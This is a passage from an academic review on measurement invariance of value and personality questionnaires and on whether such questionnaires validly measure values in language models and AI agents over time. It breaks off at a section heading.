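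The results were much better over a shorter period. In *A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements*, Davidov (2008) compared the first two rounds, about two years apart, separately in each of 19 countries. He established metric and scalar invariance in every country, although he had to modify the model in ten. The model distinguished only seven values, because the questionnaire had two items for most values and could not separate some neighbours on the circle. An operator using the PVQ-21 may therefore be unable to separate benevolence from universalism.

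The two studies are compatible. Two rounds allow one comparison between rounds, while eleven allow 55, and full invariance requires the loadings to be equal in all of them. A drift in the loadings that is too small to matter over two years can also add up over twenty.

Davidov found comparisons between countries harder than comparisons over time. Across the 25 countries of the second round, even metric invariance failed until he reduced the set to 14. The language and translation usually stay the same within a country, which removes two common reasons for people to read an item differently.

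A longer questionnaire can make invariance easier to establish. Cieciuch and Davidov (2012), in *A comparison of the invariance properties of the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21*, gave all 40 items to 1,204 students in Poland and Germany, then repeated the analysis with only 21 of the items. Partial scalar invariance held for nine of the ten values with 40 items and for seven with 21. Partial invariance requires at least two invariant items per value, so both items of a two-item scale must be invariant. If each item independently had an 80 per cent chance of being invariant, a two-item scale would meet this requirement 64 per cent of the time and a four-item scale 97 per cent of the time.

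Cieciuch and Davidov had to drop two items from their model of benevolence and universalism. The item about equal treatment was written to measure universalism but measured benevolence better. The item about forgiving had a loading of only 0.27 on benevolence in Poland.

Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the revised 57-item version in 49 cultural groups and found configural and metric invariance for almost all of the nineteen values. They did not expect scalar invariance, which researchers rarely find with so many groups. In both this study and the Polish and German one, each person answered the questionnaire only once, so neither study can show whether it stays invariant over time.

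### Panels that follow the same people

Panel studies avoid the problem of changing samples, and most report how stable values are. A common measure is rank-order stability, the correlation between people's scores on a value at two waves. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, a four-year study of the nineteen values, reports three-year correlations ranging from 0.30 for freedom of action to 0.56 for compliance with rules.

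Some of this apparent change is measurement error. If each scale had a reliability of 0.72, the average that Schwartz reports for the revised questionnaire, scores from the two waves would correlate at 0.72 even if people's values had not changed. Dividing the observed correlations by 0.72 gives estimated correlations of about 0.42 and 0.78 between the underlying values. This correction assumes that the scales measured the same thing at both waves, so rank-order stability alone cannot establish invariance.

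The same study measured profile stability, which compares one person's ordering of the nineteen values at two waves. It averaged 0.66 for the whole profile and 0.45 for the distinctive part, which is left after subtracting the ordering that people share. Profile stability is useful for studying AI agents because an analyst can calculate it for a single respondent. But a high figure for an agent could reflect an ordering common to most agents, with benevolence near the top and power near the bottom.

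Changes in the adolescents' values followed the circle of values. This supports the check described earlier, in which a real rise in benevolence should come with a fall in power and achievement. The support is indirect because the pattern comes from correlations across many adolescents, who differed widely in how stable their values were.

Children provide a harder test, because their values change faster than adults' values. Cieciuch, Davidov and Algesheimer (2016), in *The Stability and Change of Value Structure and Priorities in Childhood*, questioned 801 Polish children three times at yearly intervals, starting at ages 7 to 11. The children ranked pictures of a character doing things such as helping others. The circular structure of values was already present and did not change, but conservation values became less important to the children and openness to change became more important.

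A stable circle means that the same values still go together, but it does not establish equal intercepts, which are also needed to compare means. The ranking format prevents a child who likes everything from raising all ten scores at once. However, ranking one value higher forces another lower, which builds some of the opposition between values into the answers.

The circular structure of values may be less settled within a single child than across children. *Development of Intra-Individual Value Structures in Middle-Childhood* found that individual children's values fitted the circle best at ages 9 to 10, and less well before and after. The circle can therefore look stable in a whole sample while its fit to individual members changes.

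Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *Value incoherence precedes value change*, tested whether people with less coherent values change their values more later. They combined thirteen panels from seven cultures, with 7,126 participants aged between 6 and 18 at the start. For each participant, they calculated how far the first answers departed from the theoretical circle of values and from the typical structure in that sample. For example, a child who rates both helping others and having power over them as very important departs from the circle. Participants with less coherent values did change more afterwards, and the relationship was stronger when coherence was measured against the sample's own structure.

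Daniel and colleagues interpret this as evidence that internal conflict leads people to change their values, but careless or confused answering could produce the same association. A child who picks answers at random will look incoherent at the first wave and give different answers at the second, without any change in values. Asking the same questions twice within a few days would help separate the two explanations, since values should hardly change in that time but random answers would.

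Adults' values change more slowly. Daniel and colleagues cite studies in which they rarely changed, except after events such as immigration or a terror attack. Smallenbroek, Arant and Boehnke, in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, found more change over longer periods. They followed 1,209 highly educated peace activists and a representative German sample of 19,566 people, and found that all values changed up to the age of 40. Self-transcendence and conservation rose with age, while self-enhancement fell.

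Openness to change followed a curve in the activist panel but declined in the general population panel. The panels had different members, and the research also used two different instruments. Smallenbroek and colleagues had checked in a third sample that the instruments were comparable, using multidimensional scaling, which places values with similar answers close together on a map. A matching map is again evidence about structure, but it doesn't show whether the two instruments give equal scores to people with equal values.

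### Approximate invariance

Approximate invariance allows small differences between corresponding loadings or intercepts, whereas the exact test requires them to be equal. In the Bayesian version, the analyst assumes in advance that each difference comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a small variance, such as 0.01 or 0.05. The estimates can then differ slightly, and the analyst frees any parameter whose estimate differs too much from its counterpart.

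Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, applied both the exact and the approximate invariance test to six rounds of the European Social Survey in 15 countries. They chose universalism because it is the only value the PVQ-21 measures with three items. Of the 90 combinations of country and round, 37 passed the exact test with one intercept freed, and 73 passed the approximate test with a variance of 0.05.

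Many of the exclusions under the exact test had little to do with change over time. In Switzerland and Denmark, the items about understanding different people and caring for nature worked differently than in other countries in all six rounds. These two countries account for 12 of the 53 excluded combinations, although each country's data might have been comparable across rounds.

The choice of method changed the conclusions. By raw scores, universalism rose considerably in Poland between 2002 and 2012, but the approximate model showed no difference. In Ireland, the raw scores were level and the model showed a slight rise. Zercher and colleagues conclude that the raw scores are biased, because only the approximate model fitted acceptably. But its fit was marginal. The fit statistic, which should be near 0.50 for a well-fitting model, was 0.052 for the 73 combinations. The Polish result therefore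 shows that a trend can depend on the measurement model, but it is weaker evidence that universalism stayed level.

The tolerance also limits how small a change an analyst can detect. If all loadings equal 1 and each intercept may shift independently with variance δ, even an unlimited sample leaves the estimated change in the construct with a standard deviation of √(δ/*k*), where *k* is the number of items. The table gives the resulting 95 per cent margins, in points on the answer scale, for the four variances that Zercher and colleagues tried.

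| Variance δ | Shift allowed in one intercept | Margin with 2 items | Margin with 3 items | Margin with 6 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | ±0.14 | ±0.10 | ±0.08 | ±0.06 |
| 0.01 | ±0.20 | ±0.14 | ±0.11 | ±0.08 |
| 0.05 | ±0.44 | ±0.31 | ±0.25 | ±0.18 |
| 0.5 | ±1.39 | ±0.98 | ±0.80 | ±0.57 |

With the PVQ-21's two benevolence items and a variance of 0.05, a rise of 0.3 would be indistinguishable from no change. These margins assume that the items drift independently. If a new instruction moves them all in the same direction, the error can be larger, and adding items will not reduce it.

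Even approximate invariance does not hold for every scale. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2018), in *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values*, compared 15 countries and found approximate invariance in almost all rounds for openness to change and self-enhancement, but only in some of the countries for conservation and self-transcendence, which includes benevolence. The method also works for panels. Seddig and Leitgöb (2018), in *Approximate measurement invariance and longitudinal confirmatory factor analysis*, used it to allow small differences over time in the answers of the same young people.

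### The dispute over whether invariance is necessary

Some researchers think failed invariance tests matter much less than the standard view implies. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Invariance?*, argue that a main reason tests fail is that the scales have fixed ends. On a scale from 1 to 6, answers with a mean of *m* can have a variance of at most (*m* − 1)(6 − *m*). The standard deviation can therefore reach 2.5 when the mean is 3.5, but only 0.98 when it is 5.8. If one item is closer to the top than the others, its covariances shrink more and its loading appears to change, even if everyone still understands it the same way.

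Welzel and his colleagues also argue that failures of measurement invariance have little practical effect, because the constructs still relate to other variables as theory predicts. They would judge a questionnaire by those relationships.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that factor models for ordered categories can handle answers that crowd at the ends of the scale. These models use thresholds, so a crowded top category need not lower the loading. This answers the objection in principle, but if nearly everyone picks the top category, the data contain little information about the loading under any model.

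In their second reply, Welzel's group prefers a formative view, in which the items together define the construct, much as income, education and occupation define social status. In a factor model, by contrast, the construct produces the answers. Formative items need not correlate, so a factor model may be the wrong test for them. Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel's group gives too little theoretical reason to treat values this way.

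They also argue that relationships with other variables cannot replace invariance tests, because comparing those relationships already assumes comparable scores. The commentary *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* supports this argument with simulations and survey data in which bias affected the expected relationships. It also concedes that factor analysis can mislead when the data violate its assumptions. Welzel's group responded in *Against the Mainstream* with a mathematical proof that differences in group means on closed scales produce non-invariance.

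The dispute has consequences for the index of emancipative values that Welzel created, which covers support for autonomy, choice, equality and voice. *GYROval* cites an analysis by Sokolov in which only the part of the index about reproductive and personal choice was comparable across countries.

A more radical position holds that valid comparisons do not require invariance, either between groups or between occasions. Researchers observe the construct only through the answers, so they cannot tell from the data alone whether a difference is "true" or reflects a difference in measurement. Researchers routinely report the average effect of a medical treatment that helps some patients more than others, and on this view they can likewise report the average change across items that changed by different amounts.

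In the earlier example with three benevolence items, a partial invariance model frees the item that rose and shows no change in benevolence, while the simple average shows a rise of 0.3. If the item rose because the agent came to care more about the people it serves, freeing it removes part of what the operator wanted to measure. The average is misleading if the item rose because the agent now takes "the people around" one to mean different people. Telling these explanations apart requires knowledge of the item and the agent.

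This argument is convincing against automatic rules for dropping items, but less so as a reason to skip the tests, because tests often alert researchers to items that need explaining. The argument's proponents accept this use of the tests and agree that researchers must show on other grounds that the items have equivalent content.

### Comparing one respondent with itself

Each position leads to a different procedure for the customer-service agent whose benevolence score rose from 4.5 to 5.5. On the standard view, which Meuleman and colleagues defend, the operator needs evidence of scalar invariance, or at least partial invariance, before calling this a rise in benevolence. Even a perfect result for a population of agents would not establish that this agent's benevolence rose, because the population can pass the test while one agent interprets the items quite differently from before.

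Welzel's argument about fixed scales also applies to the agent. As the agent's average answer rises from 4.5 to 5.5, the largest possible standard deviation of its answers falls from 2.3 to 1.5. A genuine rise in benevolence could therefore change the estimated loadings and make the questionnaire appear to have failed. The argument is weaker for a small change near the middle of the scale.

Following Welzel, the operator would check whether the score still relates to other things as it did before, such as whether the agent still puts more effort into customers' problems when its score is higher. This check needs many waves, because two waves give only two points, and a straight line fits any two points. Meuleman's objection also still applies, because an instruction to be warm and affirmative could raise both the score and the apparent effort, and the relationship would look unchanged.

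On the radical view, the operator needs no test to report that the agent's average answer to these items rose by one point. To call that a change in values, the operator must still argue that the items mean the same thing to the agent as before, and the several hundred named customers in its memory are a reason to doubt that.

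## Comparisons of human and model answers to the same questionnaires

All these procedures assume that the questionnaire measured the agent's values on the first day. If it did not, equal loadings and intercepts eight months later would mean only that both scores reflect the same irrelevant property. Researchers can examine this assumption at a single point in time by treating people and language models as two groups and checking whether one measurement model fits both. They have mostly used questionnaires that measure the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Unlike the PVQ, these usually contain reverse-keyed items.

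### Agreement with opposite statements

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave 50 Big Five items to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and compared the answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken the same test online. They rescored the reverse-keyed items so that a high number always meant more of the trait, and subtracted each respondent's average on these items from their average on the forward-keyed ones. The difference should be about 0 for someone who answers by content and 4 for someone who strongly agrees with every item. People averaged close to 0, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and the other two models scored up to 1.5. The models tended to agree both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. The evidence for GPT-4 is weaker, since about 11 per cent of people had a difference at least as large as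 GPT-4's.

The same researchers then looked for the five factors. When they repeated a questionnaire, the models gave the same answer to most items every time, which left too little variation for a factor analysis. So they asked each model to answer a 60-item inventory as 100 fictional characters, such as a vegan with a marketing job who practises yoga. In human data, the items for each trait load mainly on one component, and reverse-keyed items load on it with the opposite sign. No model's answers had this structure. Configural invariance between people and models therefore failed, and there was no point in comparing loadings or intercepts.

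The fit statistics differ less between language models and people than this conclusion suggests, because the five-factor model fit both poorly. Its CFI was at most 0.58 for GPT-4 and 0.71 for people answering a similar questionnaire, while the usual threshold is 0.95. A more detailed model, which splits each trait into three facets and adds a factor for general agreement, separates the groups better. It fits human answers acceptably or nearly so, but the estimation never converged for the language models. Cronbach's alpha did not reveal these problems. When the language models could see their earlier answers, alpha averaged 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.94 for Llama 2, compared with 0.87 for people.

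Three models from 2023 are a small and dated sample, but a much larger study found a similar problem. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) assessed five Big Five inventories and gave the most suitable one to 244 models from 49 families. Four of the five traits were nearly indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92. Differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variance in scores. The study also examined content validity, which is how well the items cover the construct for the respondents in question. Items adapted for language models could reach a sufficient level, but the original human items did not.

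### Separating a trait from a response bias

Differences between models' questionnaire scores may come from the trait being measured or from habits of answering. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, developed a way to tell which contributes more. They tested 56 models trained to follow instructions, using 29 instruments. Five were the Big Five scales of a 300-item inventory, which 20,993 people had also answered. The other 24 measured attitudes to risk through questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries, and had data from 1,507 people. Each model answered every item in a fresh conversation, with randomness switched off.

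Their measurement model for respondent *i* and item *j* is

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ.

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait and ε is noise. The keying *k* is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. The response bias *b* is a tendency towards one end of the scale, or towards one labelled option, whatever the item says. If a respondent answers enough items for the noise to average out, the mean raw answers to the forward-keyed items (F) and to the reverse-keyed items (R) are

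F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b.

The trait moves the two means in opposite directions, while the bias moves them together. Across respondents, their covariance is therefore

cov(F, R) = cov(θ + b, b − θ) = var(b) − var(θ).

A negative covariance means that respondents differ more in the trait, and a positive one that they differ more in bias. Meyer and colleagues also assume that trait and bias are independent. The two means then have the same variance, var(θ) + var(b), and their correlation ρ gives the share of bias in the systematic differences between respondents:

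var(b) / [var(θ) + var(b)] = (1 + ρ) / 2.

The correlations have opposite signs in the two groups:

| Trait | 56 models | 51 models whose answers varied | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

Applying the formula to these correlations gives the bias shares that *GYROval* cites, 81 to 90 per cent for models and 9 to 16 per cent for people. Five models gave the same numerical answer to all 300 items. Without them, the correlations in the second column still imply a bias share of about 78 to 87 per cent.

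Among the 46 models with public weights (1 to 70 billion parameters), larger models were only slightly less biased. The correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across the five traits, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The other ten models were proprietary: three Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.4, two Qwen models, one Gemini and one Grok, all questioned in April and May 2026. Their bias was lower. It was about the same as the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and roughly twice as large for openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions, and newer models may differ.

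Unlike the models of 2023, which tended to agree with everything, some models in this study leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. A general tendency to please the user is therefore unlikely to explain their answers. Reverse-keyed items cannot detect a tendency to choose answers that look good, so this method counts that tendency as part of the trait.

### From differences between models to changes in one agent

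The same equations give estimates for a single respondent:

θ̂ = m + (F − R)/2

b̂ = (F + R)/2 − m.

An operator could apply them to an agent at each wave if the questionnaire had items of both kinds. The midpoint of the PVQ's six-point scale is 3.5. The table gives three possible results for a hypothetical benevolence scale with reverse-keyed items.

| | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Estimated trait | Estimated bias |
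|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Eight months later, case A | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Eight months later, case B | 5.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

The forward-keyed items rise by half a point in both cases. In case A the agent has only shifted its answers towards the high end of the scale, while in case B the trait has risen. With the PVQ, the operator would see 5.5 in both cases.

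The figure of 81 to 90 per cent describes differences between models, each answering once in its default state, so it does not predict how often case A will occur. A constant bias, however large, cancels when the operator subtracts an agent's first score from its second, but a small bias that grew after new instructions would make the measured change misleading. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was fairly stable across scales within the same inventory, and less stable between questionnaires and tasks. They did not follow any model over time, or change its memory or instructions, so they have no evidence on whether the bias stays constant in a working agent.

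### Keying and apparent reliability

An earlier calculation showed that a tendency to agree can produce a high alpha, and the models' answers confirm this. In their answers, the average correlation between an instrument's items depended almost entirely on its proportion of reverse-keyed items. Across the 29 instruments, the two measures correlated at −0.95 in models, compared with −0.41 in people. When nearly all items were forward-keyed, the models' average correlation between items was 0.61 and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. The average correlation was about zero when the keying was balanced, and alpha was as low as −0.52 for one task.

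A short calculation shows why bias produces this pattern. Take respondents who differ only in bias, so that the raw answers to any two items correlate at *r*. After the analyst rescores the reverse-keyed items, two items with the same keying still correlate at *r*, but two with opposite keying correlate at −*r*. If a proportion *p* of a long scale is reverse-keyed, the average correlation is about

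r(1 − 2p)².

If *r* is 0.61, this gives 0.61 when no items are reverse-keyed, 0.15 when a quarter are, and 0 when half are. Respondents who differ only in the trait would not show this decline, because rescoring makes all their correlations positive.

Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis under ten conditions, varying the order of the options, whether the model saw its earlier answers, and how they extracted the answer. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. They also checked whether the models were just misreading negations, which are common in reverse-keyed items. When they left out the negated items of the personality inventory, the results hardly changed.

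The tests included no value questionnaires, so extending the result to values is an inference. But the PVQ has no reverse-keyed items, and bias inflated alpha most in questionnaires without them. A high alpha for benevolence in a set of models is therefore no reason to think that the items measure benevolence in those models. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the direction of the response scale for half of the items, an easy remedy that nobody has yet tested. A preference for high numbers would then raise some scores and lower others. The remedy wouldn't work for a model that prefers the words "very much like me" wherever they appear on the scale.

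### The structure of values in models' answers

Studies of values have mostly tested whether models' answers form Schwartz's circle. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave the 57-item PVQ-RR to six models 300 times for each of five prompts, with all the items in one conversation. The basic prompt contained little more than the standard instructions. The others asked the model to answer as a person with a given name, as someone of a given age, gender, job and hobby, as a character it had written itself, or, in a method called value anchoring, as a person who holds a particular value, such as "obeying all rules and laws".

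For each prompt, a two-dimensional map shows how the nineteen values correlated across the runs. The table gives the distance between this map and the one from the 53,472 people studied by Schwartz and Cieciuch, with randomness switched off. A distance of 0 would mean the maps were identical.

| Model | Basic | Value anchor | Demographic | Written character | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
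| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 27B | – | 0.16 | – | 0.31 | 0.23 |

The basic prompt produced the least human-like map for every model with a figure. It also produced little variation between runs and inconsistent ratings of items meant to measure the same value. GPT-4 ranked conformity to rules first, where people rank it sixteenth, and ranked the caring part of benevolence eighteenth, where people rank it first. An operator who gives the questionnaire to an agent without assigning the agent a character is using a similar prompt.

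Value anchoring brought every model close to the human map. Rozen and colleagues explain this by the way the anchor affected the other values. In five of the six models, the anchored value got the highest score, and the scores of the others fell in a smooth wave with their distance around the circle. This pattern is enough to produce the circle. Suppose that a value at angle φ gets the score cos(φ − α) when the anchor is at angle α, and that the anchors are evenly spaced. The correlation between two values across all anchors is then

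corr(φ₁, φ₂) = cos(φ₁ − φ₂).

With nineteen values, neighbours on the circle would correlate at about 0.95, and values on opposite sides at close to −1.

A model could produce such a wave by judging how well each portrait fits the instruction it has just read. Rozen and colleagues take the result as a sign that the models implicitly understand how human values are organised. That is plausible, but a model could know which values go together without holding them itself.

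*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used a Q-sort instead of rating scales. In a Q-sort, respondents sort statements into columns from most to least important, and each column holds a fixed number of statements. This one had 140 statements and nine columns, so even a respondent who approved of every statement had to put eight in the lowest column. Thirty-five people and twelve models did the task. Each model did it ten times at each of two randomness settings, which gave 240 model sorts.

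The people's sorts formed three shared viewpoints, which served as the reference structure. The models matched it weakly. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 came closest, at 0.37 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. Models with more consistent sorts did not necessarily match the human structure better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's repeated sorts correlated with each other at 0.98 or more, but its similarity to the human structure was at most 0.07, while GPT-5.1's sorts correlated at only about 0.47. Two Qwen models gave the same sort every time, so there was no variation from which to calculate a structure.

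This comparison can understate how similar the models are to humans, because the human structure comes from differences between people's viewpoints, whereas each model's structure comes from differences between its own repeated sorts. If a model had one stable set of priorities, those differences would be mostly noise, which should not resemble human viewpoints. Correlating each model's average sort with the closest human viewpoint avoids this problem, but these correlations were also low, with a median of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.33.

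Rozen and colleagues had found much closer agreement, with correlations above 0.8 between many models' rankings and the human one. They ranked nineteen values, each averaged over three items and many runs, while Zheng and colleagues compared 140 single statements. Models may therefore rank broad values much as people do but differ from them on most specific statements. Results also depend heavily on the prompt's wording. When Zheng and colleagues paraphrased the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average sorts under the two wordings correlated at 0.10 at one randomness setting and 0.30 at the other, though each average came from only three sorts. An operator who changed the instructions between waves could mistake a difference this large for a change in values.

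### Structure without a respondent

The human structure of values can appear even when no person or model answers the questionnaire. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, used only the text of the 57 PVQ-RR items. They used models to convert each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that items with similar meanings get similar numbers.

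Raw embeddings of questionnaire items resemble one another because the items share a style and sentence pattern. Pellert and colleagues therefore subtracted the average embedding of all 57 items from each one, much as analysts centre PVQ scores. Opposed values then became negatively correlated, as Schwartz's theory requires. They also compared the similarity of each pair of the nineteen values with the correlation between the same two values in human answers. Across the 171 pairs, the similarities and the human correlations correlated at 0.74, so the text of the items accounted for 55 per cent of the variance in the human structure. The best embedding model also arranged the values in a rough circle, and its average alpha was 0.77, compared with 0.70 in the human data.

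Lists of numbers that represent sentences have no priorities, yet they show high internal consistency and a circular structure, which are two of the usual checks on a value questionnaire. When a language model's answers pass both checks, the meaning of the items may therefore be the whole explanation. This does not show that people's answers have the same origin, and 45 per cent of the variance in the human structure remains unexplained. Pellert and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaire is freely available online and may have been in the models' training data, although they doubt that this matters much.

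*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) also found Schwartz's circle inside a language model. The study compared the internal directions that are active when a model expresses values unprompted with those active when it is instructed to express them. Only the part common to both, not the part that distinguished them, reproduced the circle. The study interprets the common part as representing the meaning of value concepts, which is consistent with the embedding result.

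This weakens the check proposed earlier, that a real rise in benevolence should come with a fall in power and achievement. If an operator instructs an agent to be warm and caring, the agent may rate portraits of caring people higher and portraits of ambitious people lower because the texts fit or clash with the instruction. The circle is still useful when benevolence and power rise by the same amount, because a change in how the agent uses the scale is then a better explanation than a change in values.

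Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Do LLMs Have Values?* that models have values of their own, based on a much larger comparison. They sent 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the answers in the same ten-value space as those of about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents. The models clustered tightly at or beyond the edge of the human range. Most were further from the closest country than any two countries were from each other, and about 92 per cent of the gap came from differences in averages.

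A response bias shared by many models would also move their average answers away from people's, and Meyer and colleagues found that such biases can be stable. Zhang and colleagues define a model's values as a latent, stable preference structure, so they need to exclude other stable habits. Part of their evidence for stability comes from a task in which models predict a message's emoji. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o repeated their answers far more consistently than they got them right, which shows a persistent habit but not a value.

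### The charge of an ontological error

Some researchers think that better experiments of this kind would not solve the basic problem. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, revised in May 2026, call it an ontological error to read a model's score on a human test as strong evidence of a human-like trait. They compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

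One argument against interpreting language models' scores as if they were human scores starts from how psychologists build a test. Psychologists define a construct, write items for a particular population, collect answers from a sample of it, estimate the loadings, and revise the items until the statistical model fits. The meaning of a score depends on those estimates. A language model does not belong to the population, so the loadings may not apply to it. The construct may not apply either, since the Big Five summarise how people differ, and those differences arise from having bodies and living in societies. Anyone who wants to interpret a language model's score in the human sense therefore has to validate the test again for language models.

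The position paper also explains why human-looking scores are weak evidence of a shared trait. On many five-point personality scales, people average close to 3. A model that gives the same answer to every item of a balanced scale will also average about 3 once the reverse-keyed items are reverse-scored. Finding no difference between the average scores of models and people is therefore not a serious test of whether they share the trait.

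For example, in a sample of 470 people, an item about being inventive loaded at 0.60 on openness, so the trait explained 36 per cent of the variance in the answers. In 100 repetitions of the questionnaire with GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained only about 6 per cent. The researchers conclude that the item cannot measure personality in models.

The difference between the human and GPT-4 loadings does not show that the item works worse for GPT-4. The human loading comes from differences between people, while the GPT-4 loading comes from random variation between one model's repeated answers. If GPT-4 had a fixed level of openness, that level could not explain any variation between repetitions, and the loading would be low however well the item worked. The same would be true of a person who took the test 100 times in a week. Repeated answers from one agent therefore cannot stand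 in for a population of agents.

Sühr and colleagues concede that nobody can prove that models lack personality. They adopt a definition under which a test is valid if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. The evidence so far casts more doubt on the causal part of this definition, because most of the differences between models' scores come from something other than the attribute. Meyer and colleagues similarly warn against concluding that models have no dispositions, since the problem may be items such as "I like to go to parties", which presuppose a body and a social life.

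The main evidence on the other side comes from Serapio-García and colleagues (2025), who gave Big Five inventories to models instructed to have a trait at a particular level. According to *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), a study of simulated social networks, the questionnaires recovered the intended levels with substantial validity. An earlier version of the Serapio-García paper used the 300-item inventory that Meyer and colleagues later chose, and reported higher reliability for Google's PaLM models than Sühr's group found for GPT-4 and Llama 2 in 2023. Sühr's group suggested that the longer inventory might work better, or that PaLM might be better at imitating human variation.

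The two sets of results may be compatible, because instructions add variation in the trait. In a group of uninstructed models with a bias variance of 0.17 and a trait variance of 0.03, bias makes up 85 per cent of the systematic differences. If instructions to be very shy, very outgoing and so on add 0.80 to the trait variance but leave the models' answering habits unchanged, the share of bias falls to 17 per cent, close to the human figure.

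Recovering an instructed level shows that the score responds when an operator changes the agent in a known way, but not that it would respond in the same way to a change that arose from months of work with customers. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* adds that personality measurements in models are unstable across paraphrases, item order and conversation history, so a trait confirmed by questionnaire may not last through a long interaction. Because models may have seen common items in training, *FATE-5* (2026), a method for controlling the personality that a model expresses, uses different inventories for training and evaluation and also evaluates dialogue.

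*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) uses human answers as a benchmark for the distribution of scores, without claiming that models are psychologically equivalent to humans. Under this approach, a profile describes how a model responds to a fixed set of questions. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning still changed some models' scores and which items they would answer, though the effect was small for GPT-5.4. In *Is Machine Psychology here?*, Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues call for testing standards comparable to those psychologists have developed over decades. Other researchers build questionnaires from models' own answers. One such questionnaire has five factors with no reliable correlation with the Big Five.

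The functional approach, like the radical view of invariance, would let the operator report that the customer-service agent's answers had changed without saying that its values had changed. The report would be useful only if the answers indicated something about how the agent treats customers. Ye and colleagues found in their review that the values models express in questionnaires often differ from those they express in open-ended conversation.

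## Comparisons of models before and after training

Researchers have also given the same questionnaire to one model before and after training. Of the cases studied so far, this is the closest to an agent that keeps learning, because the weights change while the model remains, in some sense, the same respondent. Training first produces a base model, which only continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate example answers, followed by preference optimisation, which teaches it to favour the better of two answers.

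Training a base model to be an assistant changes it much more than a few months of customer conversations would change an agent. Studies of that training can reveal what kinds of change are possible, but not how large they would be in the customer-service agent. Studies that fine-tune a finished assistant on a small dataset are closer to the agent's situation.

### An instrument built from models' answers

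The largest comparison of this kind uses an instrument made for language models. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, started from an earlier study in which 50 models answered 1,411 items from human questionnaires. They looked for the dimensions on which the models' answers differed and found two, rather than scoring the answers on human traits. They built a 48-item questionnaire with 24 items for each dimension, four of them reverse-keyed.

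One scale measures how readily a model claims distress, loss of control, faults or risky ambitions, with items such as "I tend to be lazy". The other measures how readily it claims a pleasant inner life of warmth, enjoyment, absorption in stories and a sense of meaning, with items such as "Even little things can make me happy". Plisiecki and colleagues call this a permitted inner life, because developers reward assistants for describing themselves this way. In their theory, post-training instills these pleasant self-descriptions and separately restricts claims of the unsafe experiences on the first scale. Neither scale measures Schwartz's values, although one item on the first, about an ambition to gain power, is close to his power value.

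The questionnaire had three versions with different wording. Scores on the same scale correlated at 0.84 across versions, and scores on different scales correlated at 0.27, so the scales measure something more general than reactions to particular sentences.

Forty-one of the original 50 models were still available eight months after the first study. On the same 24 items per scale, their old and new scores correlated at 0.93 for both scales. Single items correlated at only 0.56, but items that appeared twice in the original data had correlated at 0.53, so single answers varied almost no more over eight months than they had within the original data. Longer scales were stable because averaging reduces the noise in single answers.

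This retest gives operators a useful baseline because it suggests how little scores move when nobody deliberately retrains the model. It does not test invariance, because the correlation would still be 0.93 if every model's score had risen by the same amount. The models also answered each item in a fresh conversation, with no memory from months of work.

### What changed in the scores

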